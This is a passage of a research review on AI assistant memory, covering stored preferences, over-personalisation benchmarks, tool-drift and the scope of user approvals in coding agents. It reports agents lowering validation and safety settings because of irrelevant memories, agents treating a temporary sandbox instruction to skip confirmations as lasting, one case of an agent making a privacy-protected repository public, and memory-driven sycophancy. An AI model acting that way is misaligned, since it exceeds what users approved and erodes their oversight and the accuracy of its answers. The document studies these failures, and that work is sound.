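The second stage trained the writer on these examples and three further tasks: revising records as new conversation arrived, selecting the records that a question depended on, and preserving the exact products, quantities and addresses that an order needed. Training rewarded it for reproducing the target text, not for how well an assistant then served the user.

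This training teaches the scope field less well than the others. The researchers inserted each annotated preference using one of three templates, for active, updated and retracted preferences, and all three contain the words "scope: always". The writer could learn narrower scopes only from records written by other models. When the researchers prepared the second-stage targets, they checked the format but not whether the content was true.

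One of the paper's case studies contains an error of this kind. A user writes about an expensive dog food, "I will keep buying it until he stops liking it." The record gives the brand the scope "always", which drops the user's condition for stopping. The agent still ordered the right brand, because the dog still liked it.

#### What the fields add

Lu and colleagues tested the system with two large models, Qwen and DeepSeek, as the assistants reading its records. On PersonaMem-v2, a set of 5,000 multiple-choice questions about users with long and changing histories, Qwen answered 53.7% correctly, compared with 48.9% using the best of five other memory systems. DeepSeek scored 48.4%, compared with 43.8%. Both models scored higher when they read the conversation history itself, but it was about 60 times as long as the records.

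VitaBench 2.0 has 771 tasks, such as ordering deliveries and booking travel, and the assistants attempted each one four times. The Qwen assistant succeeded in all four attempts on 13.1% of tasks with HabitusMem and 13.0% with the full history. The DeepSeek assistant did so on 12.8% with HabitusMem and 11.0% with the full history.

Most of this benefit came from choosing notes to suit the current request. When the request was hidden from the writer, accuracy fell to about 40% and 34%. The evidence, scope and status fields contributed little. A writer trained to produce plain notes without them scored only 1.3 and 1.9 points lower on the questions, and on the tasks, assistants with plain notes succeeded in all four attempts more often.

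Neither benchmark isolates scope, so Lu and colleagues also wrote 90 short tests covering ten topics. Within each group of tests, the question and its four possible answers stay the same while one detail of the history changes. The table gives the number of correct answers out of ten:

| What the history contains | Full records, Qwen | Full records, DeepSeek | Plain notes, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
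| The user bought the item for themselves | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The user bought it as a gift | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A preference for time with a partner, and a question about such time | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A preference for time with a partner, and a question about time alone | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| A preference that still holds | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A preference the user has withdrawn | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A preference that a newer one has replaced | 9 | 9 | 8 |

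The row about time alone is the direct test of scope. The writer recorded the condition in all ten cases, but DeepSeek applied the preference anyway in most of them, so recording scope correctly doesn't ensure that an assistant will respect it. The same is true of withdrawn preferences, which the full records always marked as retracted. Qwen's improvement from seven to ten suggests that the scope field can help, but that is a difference of only three questions.

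The gift results are less worrying than they look. In one test, the user mentions getting into jasmine tea, later buys some for a sister, and then asks what to buy for themselves. The answer key marks jasmine tea as wrong, although the user had said they liked it.

### Temporary instructions that replace lasting ones

A system that marks old preferences as superseded must also distinguish a change of mind from an exception. *LifeFuse-Mem* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a standing rule to ask the user before taking any external action. During one debugging session, the user tells it to skip confirmations because everything is running in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm. If the memory treats this as an update, the agent will keep skipping confirmations after it leaves the sandbox. Zhao and colleagues call this temporary overwriting.

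One safeguard is to record the change itself. *TRANSMEM* (2026) stores the old preference, the new one, the reason for the change and the date the new one takes effect. It also collects several possible changes before a model examines them, so a single ambiguous message is less likely to trigger an update. In the sandbox case, the reason would be especially useful because a later model could see that it no longer held. But the record has no field for an end date, and waiting to collect several changes can delay recording a real one that the user mentions only once.

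Zhao and colleagues work with memory in a different form. Their system, LifeFuse-Mem, stores information in small grids of numbers inside the model, which change as the model reads and influence its answers. Nobody can attach a written limit to an entry in such a grid, so the system separates lasting from temporary information by where it writes. Each grid has eight rows, four of them changeable and four stable. For each word or piece of a word, a component called the router estimates how likely it is to belong to lasting information. If β is how strongly the model would normally write something and ρ is the router's estimate, then:

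strength of writing = β in the changeable rows, and ρ · β in the stable rows

When ρ is close to 0, the new information alters only the changeable rows. The sandbox instruction could then affect the current session without changing the confirmation rule in the stable rows.

The test consists of 1,000 invented episodes. The model first reads permanent facts and then temporary ones that contradict some of them. Let Aᵢ be 1 if the model answers question i about a permanent fact correctly after the first phase, and Rᵢ be 1 if it still gives the permanent answer after the second. Retention is:

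retention = Σ AᵢRᵢ / Σ Aᵢ

The measure ignores facts that the model never learned, so it doesn't count them as overwritten. Zhao and colleagues compared LifeFuse-Mem with δ-Mem, a similar memory without separate rows, in two small models:

| Model | Memory | Retention | Correct answers on all permanent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | δ-Mem | 57.7% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | LifeFuse-Mem | 63.7% | 20.1% |
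| SmolLM3-3B | δ-Mem | 60.3% | 20.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B | LifeFuse-Mem | 69.4% | 19.7% |

Retention improved by 6 and 9 points, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The retention questions had five answer choices, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time. The models may have learned few facts in the first phase, in which case retention partly measures whether they repeat a lucky guess. For questions about permanent facts, LifeFuse-Mem could also use a copy of its memory saved before the temporary facts were introduced, which made it easier to repeat its earlier answers.

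A more basic limit is that the system relied on labels to separate temporary facts from permanent ones. Each training example was labelled permanent or temporary, and during the test the system was given the start of the temporary phase and the kind of fact each question concerned. When the researchers removed the router's training labels, retention fell to 58.7% and 59.5%, close to the results for δ-Mem. They leave inferring the difference from unlabelled conversations to future work. An assistant would have to make that inference if a user said "skip the confirmations" without mentioning the sandbox.

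### Feedback that should change a model only sometimes

Researchers had already met the same problem in training, where a preference changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour in every conversation. In 2024, Stephan and colleagues studied feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." This instruction clearly applies only to emails to the boss, but a model trained on examples of the desired emails may drop emojis elsewhere, because the examples include no cases where its behaviour should stay the same.

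Their method, C3PO, supplies the missing examples. Suppose the feedback is that specific questions about Python code should get only code in reply, with no explanation. GPT-4 first writes questions to which this applies, such as "How can I implement backprop in Python?" It then writes near misses, such as "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" A third group of unrelated questions comes from an existing collection. Where the feedback applies, the model answers normally and then revises its answer, and training teaches it to prefer the revision. For the other two groups, training teaches it to keep giving its original answers. The quantity that training minimises has a part for each group:

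L = L_prefer(applies) + λ₁ · L_keep(unrelated) + λ₂ · L_keep(near misses)

The two λ values set how much weight training gives to preserving the old behaviour.

Stephan and colleagues tried this with 100 pieces of feedback on Mistral 7B, a small model. They measured how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied, up to a maximum of 1, and how much its behaviour changed where it shouldn't have:

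| Method | Improvement where the feedback applied | Change where it didn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Training on revised answers, and on original answers elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Training to prefer revised answers, with no other examples | 0.33 | 0.52 |
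| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

C3PO produced less improvement than prompting, but it avoided most of the unwanted change. The last two rows show the effect of the extra examples, since the model in the fifth row learned from the same revisions without them. When the researchers used a stricter method, making the model match the original's probabilities for every possible next word on the other questions, the model followed the feedback much less well where the feedback did apply.

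Mistral 7B was weak by today's standards, so the prompting results don't transfer directly to current models. But the frontier models that Yoon and colleagues tested in 2026 had similar trouble.

The method also depends on someone knowing the scope. All 100 pieces of feedback were meant to apply only in some contexts, and GPT-4 inferred those contexts from a single sentence. Given "cut this to 100 words", GPT-4 would have to guess whether an email to a friend was a case where the request applied or a near miss. Training would then put that guess in the weights, where the user couldn't read or edit it.

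Later work has tried other ways to learn from written feedback. *More Than a Score* (2026) lists one approach that combines invented examples with limits on change in unrelated contexts. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) includes the feedback in the model's training input, so that the model learns which answers attract which comments. A survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), notes that training on whole critiques preserves the most information but may teach models to follow critiques even when they are wrong.

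*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) trains a model to absorb the improvements from feedback so that it no longer needs the feedback in its prompt. This suits feedback that should apply everywhere. If a local instruction were absorbed this way, over-generalising would be especially hard to undo, because there would be no note where the user could add "for this delivery only".

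## What goes wrong when a stored preference is applied too widely in answers?

Suppose an assistant has correctly stored that a user only enjoys extremely spicy food. At a noodle restaurant, the user asks, "What should I order?" The assistant should suggest something very spicy if the user is eating alone, but something milder if they are sharing the bowl with someone who struggles with spicy food.

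Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) built 1,227 pairs of situations like these in *PairPref*. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and request, but the preference should guide only one of the answers. The pairs cover 45 preferences about food, films, shopping and similar topics. The situations differ in who the recommendation is for, who else is there, how much time or money the user has, or how the user feels. None of them includes an explicit instruction to ignore the preference.

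### Choosing a reply and writing one

Lu and colleagues tested eight models, presenting each situation in a separate call. Each call contained 16 stored memories, including the one that mattered, and an instruction to use memories when relevant without forcing them into the answer. In one version, the model chose from four replies. One followed the preference, one departed from it and said so, one departed from it without comment, and one answered a different question. In the other, the model wrote its own answer, and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether it relied on the preference and whether it suited the situation.

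Let U⁺ be how often a model uses the preference where it fits, and U⁻ how often it uses it where it doesn't. The difference measures how well the model tells the situations apart:

selectivity = U⁺ − U⁻

A model scores zero if it always uses the preference or never uses it. Pair success is stricter because the model has to get both situations right. For written answers, the first answer must use the preference, the second must not use it at all, and both must suit their situations.

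| Model | Chose the preferred option where it fits | Chose it where it doesn't | Both choices right | Used the preference in both written answers | Both written answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.0% | 18.3% | 59.5% | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2% | 14.7% | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.1% | 18.4% | 58.4% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
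| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.4% | 23.0% | 55.2% | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 71.6% | 20.3% | 54.1% | 81.2% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1% | 57.4% | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

Seven of the eight models did fairly well at choosing, but all eight did poorly when writing answers. They got both written answers right in only 3.6% to 18.3% of scored pairs, and used the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0%.

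The success rates for choosing and writing aren't directly comparable, because a written answer also fails if it relies on the preference only implicitly. The researchers also excluded pairs in which a written answer hedged, for example by suggesting one dish for eating alone and another for sharing. Excluding these pairs and those with unusable outputs removed 6% to 18% of the total, depending on the model. But scoring doesn't explain the whole gap. Even when a model had chosen correctly both times, it used the preference in both written answers for only 72% to 92% of pairs.

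The stored memory was clearly responsible. When the preference didn't fit the situation, six models had average scores between 65 and 84 out of 100 for how much they used it. When the researchers removed the memories, the averages fell to between 8 and 16, which reflects answers that happened to match the preference anyway.

In one pair, the user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. When the user's prepaid wristband had plenty of credit, Claude Opus 5 recommended hand-poured coffee both in the reply it chose and in the one it wrote. When the wristband had only enough credit for the self-service urn, Claude chose the reply recommending the house coffee, but its own answer began "Skip the urn" and suggested spending the credit on a pastry and walking to another café later. The judge marked this answer as a failure because it didn't work within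 the user's budget at the counter. A real user who drinks only hand-poured coffee might have been grateful for the advice, so it is clearer that Claude's two answers differed than which one was right.

The number of stored memories doesn't explain the mistakes. When Lu and colleagues cut the list from 16 memories to five, four of the five models they tested chose the unsuitable reply two to five percentage points more often, while the fifth, GPT-6 Astra, chose it three points less often. The researchers tried shorter lists only with ready-made replies, so the effect on answers the models write themselves is unknown.

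A stricter prompt explained that a preference can be true without being applicable. With this prompt, Claude Opus 5 chose the unsuitable reply in 3.6% of cases instead of 11.5%, but it also chose the preferred option less often when that option fit. On writing tasks, three of five models improved and two got slightly worse. GPT-6 Astra improved the most, getting both answers right in 26.8% of pairs instead of 17.9%, but it still used the preference in both answers more than half the time.

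### Why a model can judge well and write badly

Lu and colleagues suggest several explanations but haven't tested them. Ready-made replies may help because two of them show the model how it could set the preference aside, an option it has to think of itself when it writes its own answer. The model can also read directly from a preference what should go in the answer, but it has to work out what a nearly empty wristband implies. And a model that is trying to satisfy the preference may use its reasoning to get round the obstacle, as Claude did with the second café.

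Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, looked for the cause inside four smaller open models. They first asked each model only to label every stored preference "Apply" or "Suppress". They then asked the same model only to write the answer. Some of their material came from the test by Yoon and colleagues, in which a user who likes jokes or emojis needs a formal message, such as a letter to a tax official. GPT-5.4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for leakage, meaning how far they reflected preferences that didn't belong, and for fulfilment, meaning how well they reflected the ones that did. The table gives the results for these formal messages, including a remedy in which the model labels the preferences in one call and writes the message in another:

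| Model | Unsuitable preferences labelled correctly | Leakage, writing only | Leakage, separate decision | Fulfilment, writing only | Fulfilment, separate decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 84% | 9.33 | 2.71 | 7.05 | 8.31 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 79% | 9.04 | 3.32 | 7.16 | 8.39 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91% | 9.51 | 1.84 | 7.85 | 8.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 9.44 | 1.06 | 8.23 | 8.22 |

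Gemma labelled 99% of the unsuitable preferences correctly, but then included nearly all of them in its messages. While the models were handling a request to write, their internal activity still contained information about which preferences were suitable. Jang and colleagues found this by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

The researchers also tested whether the models decided correctly but then failed to follow their decisions, by asking them to label the preferences and write the answer in a single response. In eleven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, wrong labels that the model followed outnumbered correct labels that it did not follow. The labels were also less accurate than when the models only had to label the preferences. Ministral 3 8B's accuracy on unsuitable preferences fell from 84% to 19%.

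A decision can get worse in two ways. A smoke alarm may go off over burnt toast because it can't tell toast from a fire, or because somebody has set it to go off too easily. Jang and colleagues separated these possibilities by reading the model's leaning towards each label:

s = ln P(Apply) − ln P(Suppress)

Just telling the model that it would have to write an answer afterwards raised this score in all twelve combinations, by between 0.3 and 5.2. A shift of 3, about the size found for Ministral 3 8B on formal messages, would raise the probability of "Apply" from 27% to 88%. Telling the model that it would have to write the fixed phrase "Task completed." instead had little effect or lowered the score. In eleven of the twelve combinations, the models' ability to rank suitable preferences above unsuitable ones changed by no more than the margin for noise. The request for an answer makes the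 models apply preferences too readily, a shift the researchers call a generation-induced apply bias.

If the bias is a fairly constant shift, it should be possible to subtract it. Jang and colleagues estimated the average shift λ on a fifth of the data and corrected the scores on the rest:

corrected score = s − λ

For formal messages, this correction raised the share of unsuitable preferences that Ministral 3 8B labelled correctly from 15% to 71%. Its effect on the finished answers could be much smaller. On a set of everyday questions, Ministral's leakage fell only from 5.37 to 4.94, and Gemma's didn't change. The correction also requires access to the model's internal scores, which users of commercial models usually don't have.

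Making the decision in a separate call is more practical, and for formal messages it removed most of the leakage without any clear loss of fulfilment. It worked less well when the model had to infer preferences from earlier conversations, where leakage scores fell from 6.2–7.3 to 4.9–6.2. Two of the models did slightly better there when they decided and answered in one response. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-OSS 20B scored 8.04 for leakage in formal messages with little reasoning and 8.06 with a lot.

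This explanation fits the results for larger models in PairPref. When PairPref asked a model only whether the preference should guide the answer, it answered yes in 88% of the situations where the preference fitted and 25% of those where it didn't. That is far better than any model did when writing answers. But nobody has measured the bias in the eight models tested, and a separate decision with this accuracy would still let through a quarter of the unsuitable preferences.

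### Formal messages, unrelated questions and the user's opinions

AI assistants can apply stored preferences even in formal messages where few people would want them, such as by adding jokes to a loan application. Yoon and colleagues combined ten invented users with 39 tasks, such as explaining a rental history to a screening company. GPT-5.2 applied 41% of the preferences it should have held back, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86%. One message addressed a bank's loan officer as "Financial Wizard", and another to an insurance agent was signed with the user's nickname, Rambo. Every model could list the stored preferences perfectly when asked, so poor recall didn't cause these errors. Unsuitable preferences could also make the message less useful. Gemini's score for completing the task fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 5 when it had preferences in its memory.

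A preference can also be suitable without deciding the whole answer. In RPEval, a test by Feng and colleagues, the assistant may ignore a preference, let it support the answer as one suggestion among others, or let it dominate. A liking for music with a strong beat should probably dominate a request for a workout playlist, but the assistant should ignore it when the user wants something to fall asleep to. People correctly identified 86% of the preferences to ignore, whereas four models from 2025 or earlier identified between 6% and 38%.

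These figures seem to contradict the finding that models judge preferences well when they don't have to write. In Jang and colleagues' study, which used material from the same test, models correctly held back 74% to 81% of the unsuitable preferences that were stated outright. But those models were mostly newer, they had two labels instead of three, and their instructions explained that a preference might conflict with the user's intention. So a model's judgement seems to depend a good deal on how the question is asked.

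Feng and colleagues also propose a method based on the rational speech act model, with the memory added to what the listener knows. A user who wanted to fall asleep to heavy drums, for example, would probably have mentioned the drums. Language models can't reliably calculate how likely a user with a given intention is to choose a particular wording, so the method has the model write the request it would expect for each possible intention. The model ranks the intentions by how closely these requests match the real one and again by how plausible each intention is given the memory, then picks the one with the best combined rank.

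The new method reduced the severity of errors by an average of 26% across four models, compared with the best simpler prompt. The researchers also tried it on failures from a large commercial assistant and report that it resolved about 80% of them. However, a plain prompt already handled every preference correctly in 48% of those cases, compared with 73% for the new method, so the improvement is smaller than the 80% figure suggests.

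Stored preferences can affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with them. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 questions for 20 users whose histories came from long invented dialogues. In one case, a user who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between two internet protocols. GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for leaving personal details out of answers to unrelated questions when it had no memory, and 38.0 with a memory system called MemU. The test also measures excessive agreement with the user and repetition, where an assistant gives similar answers to different questions because it keeps returning to the same interests. Across all three problems, adding memory lowered scores by between 26% and 61%. Some of this drop was inevitable, because an assistant without memory has no personal details to bring in.

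#### When the memory contains an opinion

Memory can worsen sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user when it should give an accurate or balanced answer. Suppose a user once said that index funds are for people who can't think for themselves, and months later asks how people usually save for retirement. The assistant may treat the earlier opinion as a standing instruction to agree and write an answer that matches it, even though the user didn't ask for that.

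*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 cases of this kind and another 200 about leakage between areas of life, such as a memory about school affecting a medical answer. The median model failed in 98% of the opinion cases and 53% of the leakage cases. GPT-5.2 did best on both, failing in 59% and 4%. Failures became much rarer when the researchers removed the memories, so a general tendency to agree with users doesn't fully explain them.

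These percentages don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if even one of three answers was bad. They are more useful for comparing models. On a third set of 100 questions, which needed something from the memory, GPT-5.2 failed 23% and Claude Opus 4.5 failed only 2%. But Claude Opus 4.5 let irrelevant memories into its answers more often. Across all 18 models, skill at using helpful memories was only weakly related to skill at leaving out irrelevant ones.

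### What the remedies cost

The table compares how much misuse each remedy prevents with how much useful personalisation it costs:

| Remedy | Researchers | Misuse | Useful preferences or memories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping memories that don't closely resemble the request | Pulipaka and colleagues | 50% to 0% | 20% to 97% |
| Having another model select the memories | Pulipaka and colleagues | 50% to 31% | 19% to 27% |
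| Grouping memories by area of life | *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* | Down 8.8 points | 23% to 21% |
| A prompt to be selective, Gemini 3 Pro | Yoon and colleagues | 86% to 13% | 11% to 15% |
| A prompt to be selective, GPT-5.2 | Yoon and colleagues | 41% to 22% | 13% to 13% |
| A stricter prompt when choosing replies, Claude Opus 5 | Lu and colleagues | 12% to 4% | 24% to 32% |

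The first remedy keeps only memories whose wording closely matches the request. It stopped the leakage by discarding almost every memory, including nearly all the helpful ones. A relevant memory may share few words with the request, as when a user asks for dinner ideas and the memory is a note about an allergy.

In the grouping method, a model keeps every memory but sorts them under headings such as health, work and money, adding new headings as needed. The assistant then sees these groups instead of one long list. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* found that this reduced leakage in all seven models tested, and the assistants also missed slightly fewer useful memories. Using a fixed set of eleven headings or dividing the groups further helped less. None of these arrangements made much difference to sycophancy, which stayed at around 95%. The histories contained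 at most 16 memories, far fewer than a regular user might build up over a year.

Filtering memories by topic can't help with the noodle restaurant, because the preference for hot food is on topic whether or not the user is sharing. In PairPref, a model that judged relevance marked the stored preference as relevant to both situations in 98.6% of pairs, so an assistant that filters by topic would still make the same mistakes.

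Prompts are the simplest remedy, but their effects vary widely. For formal messages, an instruction to leave out unsuitable preferences removed most of Gemini's mistakes with few drawbacks, while the stricter prompt in PairPref helped written answers much less. The difference probably depends on how obvious the situation is. A letter to a bank is plainly formal, but the model has to notice a nearly empty wristband and work out what it means. Prompts can also make results worse. One model correctly handled 48% of the cases the commercial assistant had failed, but only 13% when Feng and colleagues reminded it to consider whether each preference applied.

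Hu and colleagues tested five ways of checking or condensing memories after a system had retrieved them. The methods that improved scores the most, by up to 20%, also lowered performance on a separate test of recalling useful facts by up to 8.5%. The methods that didn't reduce recall improved scores by at most 6.7%. Deciding separately whether a preference applies looks promising by comparison, since it reduced leakage in formal messages without making suitable preferences less visible, but it requires an extra model call for every answer.

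### Whether users want less personalisation

Nearly all of these tests use invented people, and a language model usually decides whether an answer has misused a preference. Real users may well enjoy more personalisation than researchers consider appropriate. Someone who has asked an assistant to call them Rambo might be delighted to see the name in an unexpected place, and the user at the coffee counter might prefer the walk to the urn.

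The researchers have checked some of their automatic judgements against people's. Yoon and colleagues kept only preferences on which three annotators agreed, and found that their model judge matched human judgements on 89% of 300 answers. But the three annotators had co-written the paper. For RPEval, agreement between the judge and two human annotators on the severity of errors was 0.87, where 1 is perfect. Pulipaka and colleagues had six people compare answers from eight models, and the resulting human ranking was close to the automatic one, which supports the order of the models more than the exact failure rates.

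The check in PairPref leaves a larger gap, because nobody checked the automatic scoring of written answers, which produced the test's most striking results. Two annotators agreed almost perfectly about when a preference applied in 200 pairs, but the researchers had rewritten situations in 107 of them after testing the models. In the 93 unchanged pairs, both annotators agreed with the original labels every time. In situations where the preference applied, they both accepted the ready-made reply that followed it only 78.5% of the time, so a model that chose that reply in 76% of cases may have been doing about as well as the material allowed.

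The best evidence about real users comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which 87 people judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Each person saw two answers by the same model, one written with their stored memories and one without, and said which they would rather receive. With an ordinary instruction to use memories where appropriate, people preferred the answer with memory in 39% of cases and the one without in 42%, and had no preference in the rest. When the instruction encouraged the model to personalise whenever possible, those figures were 35% and 49%.

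These users didn't generally want more personalisation, but many liked it when a model did it well. Under the ordinary instruction, they preferred answers with memory from Claude Opus 5 (48% to 37%) and GPT-5.2 (44% to 35%), but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memory (60% to 31%). These figures may not hold for everyday conversations, where memory often makes little difference, because the researchers picked the questions where memory changed the answer most.

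The same study found that automatic judges favour personalised answers more than people do. On the pairs where people had a strong preference, people chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time and an existing reward model 81%. Developers use reward models to score answers when training an assistant, so a reward model with this bias would lead the assistant to personalise too much. The judges in the other tests were mostly asked only whether a preference had influenced the answer, so they don't necessarily share the bias.

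*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* therefore trained a reward model on people's own choices. A language model first compared the two answers on features such as length, how relevant the memories were to the question, and whether an answer assumed too much about the user. The reward model then learned a weight for each feature:

P(user prefers the answer with memory) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂)

Each x is the difference between the answers on one feature, each w is that feature's weight, b is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a probability. For people whose judgements it hadn't seen, the model predicted strong preferences correctly 72.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2 and 55% for always picking the answer without memory. It may be hard to do much better, since people who repeated their judgements three days later chose the same side in only 74% of the cases where they had first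 expressed a strong preference.

The memory features improved the predictions, which were only 67.0% correct without them. But the two largest weights were for more headings and greater length. No one has yet trained an assistant with this reward model, so we don't know how much useful personalisation this would remove. Such an assistant might get better at leaving out unwanted personal details, but it might also write longer emails.

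## Does a preference or approval given once carry over to later actions?

A user can see that an email is too long and ask for another draft, but often can't see the details of what an agent does through a software tool. For example, an agent merging two product catalogues chooses how thoroughly to check the data and whether to save a backup, but the user may see only a message that the merge is finished. By the time anyone notices that the agent skipped the checks, the old catalogue may be gone.

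### Personal habits and professional tools

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memories about a user's private life affect the settings an agent chooses for a work tool, an effect which the researchers call tool-drift. In one example, involving a catalogue, the agent has a memory that the user skims novels, and it sets the validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

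The test has 105 invented scenarios, three for each combination of five traits and seven professional fields, such as healthcare and finance. The traits are impatience, thrift, a taste for simplicity, comfort with risk, and self-reliance. Each scenario has five or six memories that show one of these traits in private life, and a matching set of neutral memories. None of the memories is legitimately relevant to the task.

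Each model made five tool calls with each set of memories and five with neither. A fixed rule then compared the settings that mattered for performance, safety, security or regulation. If P* is the set of these settings in a scenario, and D is the set of those that were worse than without the memories, the degradation rate is:

r = |D| / |P*|

In one catalogue merge, the agent changed the validation from "comprehensive" to "quick" and the search for duplicates from "deep" to "fuzzy", but it still saved a backup. Two of the three settings got worse, so the rate was 0.67. The table gives the averages for all eight models:

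| Model | Neutral memories | Memories showing a trait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

These are worst cases, because a model rewrote each scenario up to three times to make GPT-5.2's settings drift as far as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective version. On a scale from 1 (no drift) to 5, the scenarios averaged 1.86 before rewriting and 3.88 after the third rewrite. The study doesn't estimate how often ordinary users' memories have this effect. But most of the other models drifted more than GPT-5.2, so the effect isn't specific to that model.

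The memories also tended to share words with the settings, such as "quick", because the model that wrote them could see the tool. To remove this overlap, the researchers gave each scenario memories from another scenario about the same trait and checked that they contained no words from the request or the tool's options. The difference from neutral memories fell from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4. Shared vocabulary therefore accounted for more than half of GPT-5.4's drift but little of Gemini's. A few memories can be enough to cause drift. In the scenarios about impatience, Gemini's degradation rate was 0.88 when a quarter of the memories showed the trait and 0.89 when all of them did.

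In another version, a simulated user revealed the trait in three casual messages, and a memory framework selected what to store and retrieve. One user said he ate quickly because there was no point in lingering over a plate, then told the assistant it could skip the detail when he only had a quick question. The frameworks often dropped this kind of condition and stored the preference as a general directive. Across three widely used frameworks, the degradation rate was 0.71 to 0.73 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.35 to 0.41 for GPT-5.4. These rates are a little lower than when the models received the memories directly, perhaps because the frameworks failed to store or retrieve some of them. The simulated users also had instructions to phrase the preference so that it would survive summarising, so real users are less likely to produce such durable notes.

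The models rarely checked with the user. In the scenarios about impatience, when they were free to reply in words, six of the seven models tested asked for clarification in at most 11% of attempts. The seventh, Kimi K2.5, did so in 32%.

#### What happens inside the model

Dabas and colleagues examined Llama 3.3 70B at the point where it chose a setting. They first instructed the model outright to show a trait in every tool call, and then to show the opposite. Subtracting the average internal activity in the second case from that in the first gives a direction, v, that represents the instruction. They then measured how far a set of memories M moved the model in that direction:

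π = (a_M − a_∅) · v / ‖v‖

Here a_M is the model's activity with the memories and a_∅ its activity without them. For all five traits, memories that showed the trait shifted the model's activity further than neutral ones did. A note about fast eating therefore had a similar kind of effect to an order to work fast. When the researchers pushed the activity back, 49 of 66 altered settings returned to their correct values, which is good evidence that this direction helps cause the drift. The model also paid more attention to the memories and less to the request and the tool's description. The researchers examined only Llama this way, and it dates from 2024.

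#### Defences and real tools

Prompting GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 with neutral memories. A filter that removed memories unrelated to the request worked perfectly in the main test, where private life and work had nothing in common. In 50 harder cases, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. A relevant memory in these cases might be that the user follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics, which matters for a meal plan because it implies vegetarianism.

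The researchers also scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 608 with settings that a personality trait might influence. They caused drift in 42 of a sample of 50 flagged tools, but in only 3 of 50 unflagged ones. Because they again refined the memories until drift occurred, these figures show which tools are vulnerable, not how often they fail. In one case, memories of a user who was relaxed about risk led the model to make a code repository public, although health privacy law applied to the code.

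### What an approval covers

A preference can affect an action without the user realising it, whereas an approval is a deliberate answer to a question. An approval's scope may still be unclear, because a user who lets an agent run a command once may not have considered whether it can do so again. Coding agents address this by letting the user choose the scope. When Claude Code asks to run "npm test", which runs a project's tests, the user can answer "Yes" or "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", where the asterisk stands for any text that might follow.

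How long an approval lasts depends on the product and the kind of action, according to documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI:

| What the user approves | How long the approval lasts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| One action in Claude Code, with "Yes" | That action only | That action only |
| File changes in Claude Code, with the option to allow more of them | Until the session ends | The current session |
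| A command in Claude Code, with "don't ask again" | Until the user removes the rule | Usually the current repository |
| A command added to the allow list in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Until the user removes the rule | The user's general settings |

Someone who moves from Claude Code to Codex may grant a broader approval than they are used to, because a rule in their general settings can also apply to other projects. Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. For other commands, the user has to approve each one separately or write a rule.

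Standing instructions in CLAUDE.md (or AGENTS.md, the Codex equivalent) only guide the model. A permission rule can make the software block a command, although the rule may not match the same command written differently.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. In auto mode, a second model instead of the user reviews actions that could do harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this reviewer treats whatever the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts only as a question. Auto mode also sets aside saved rules broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

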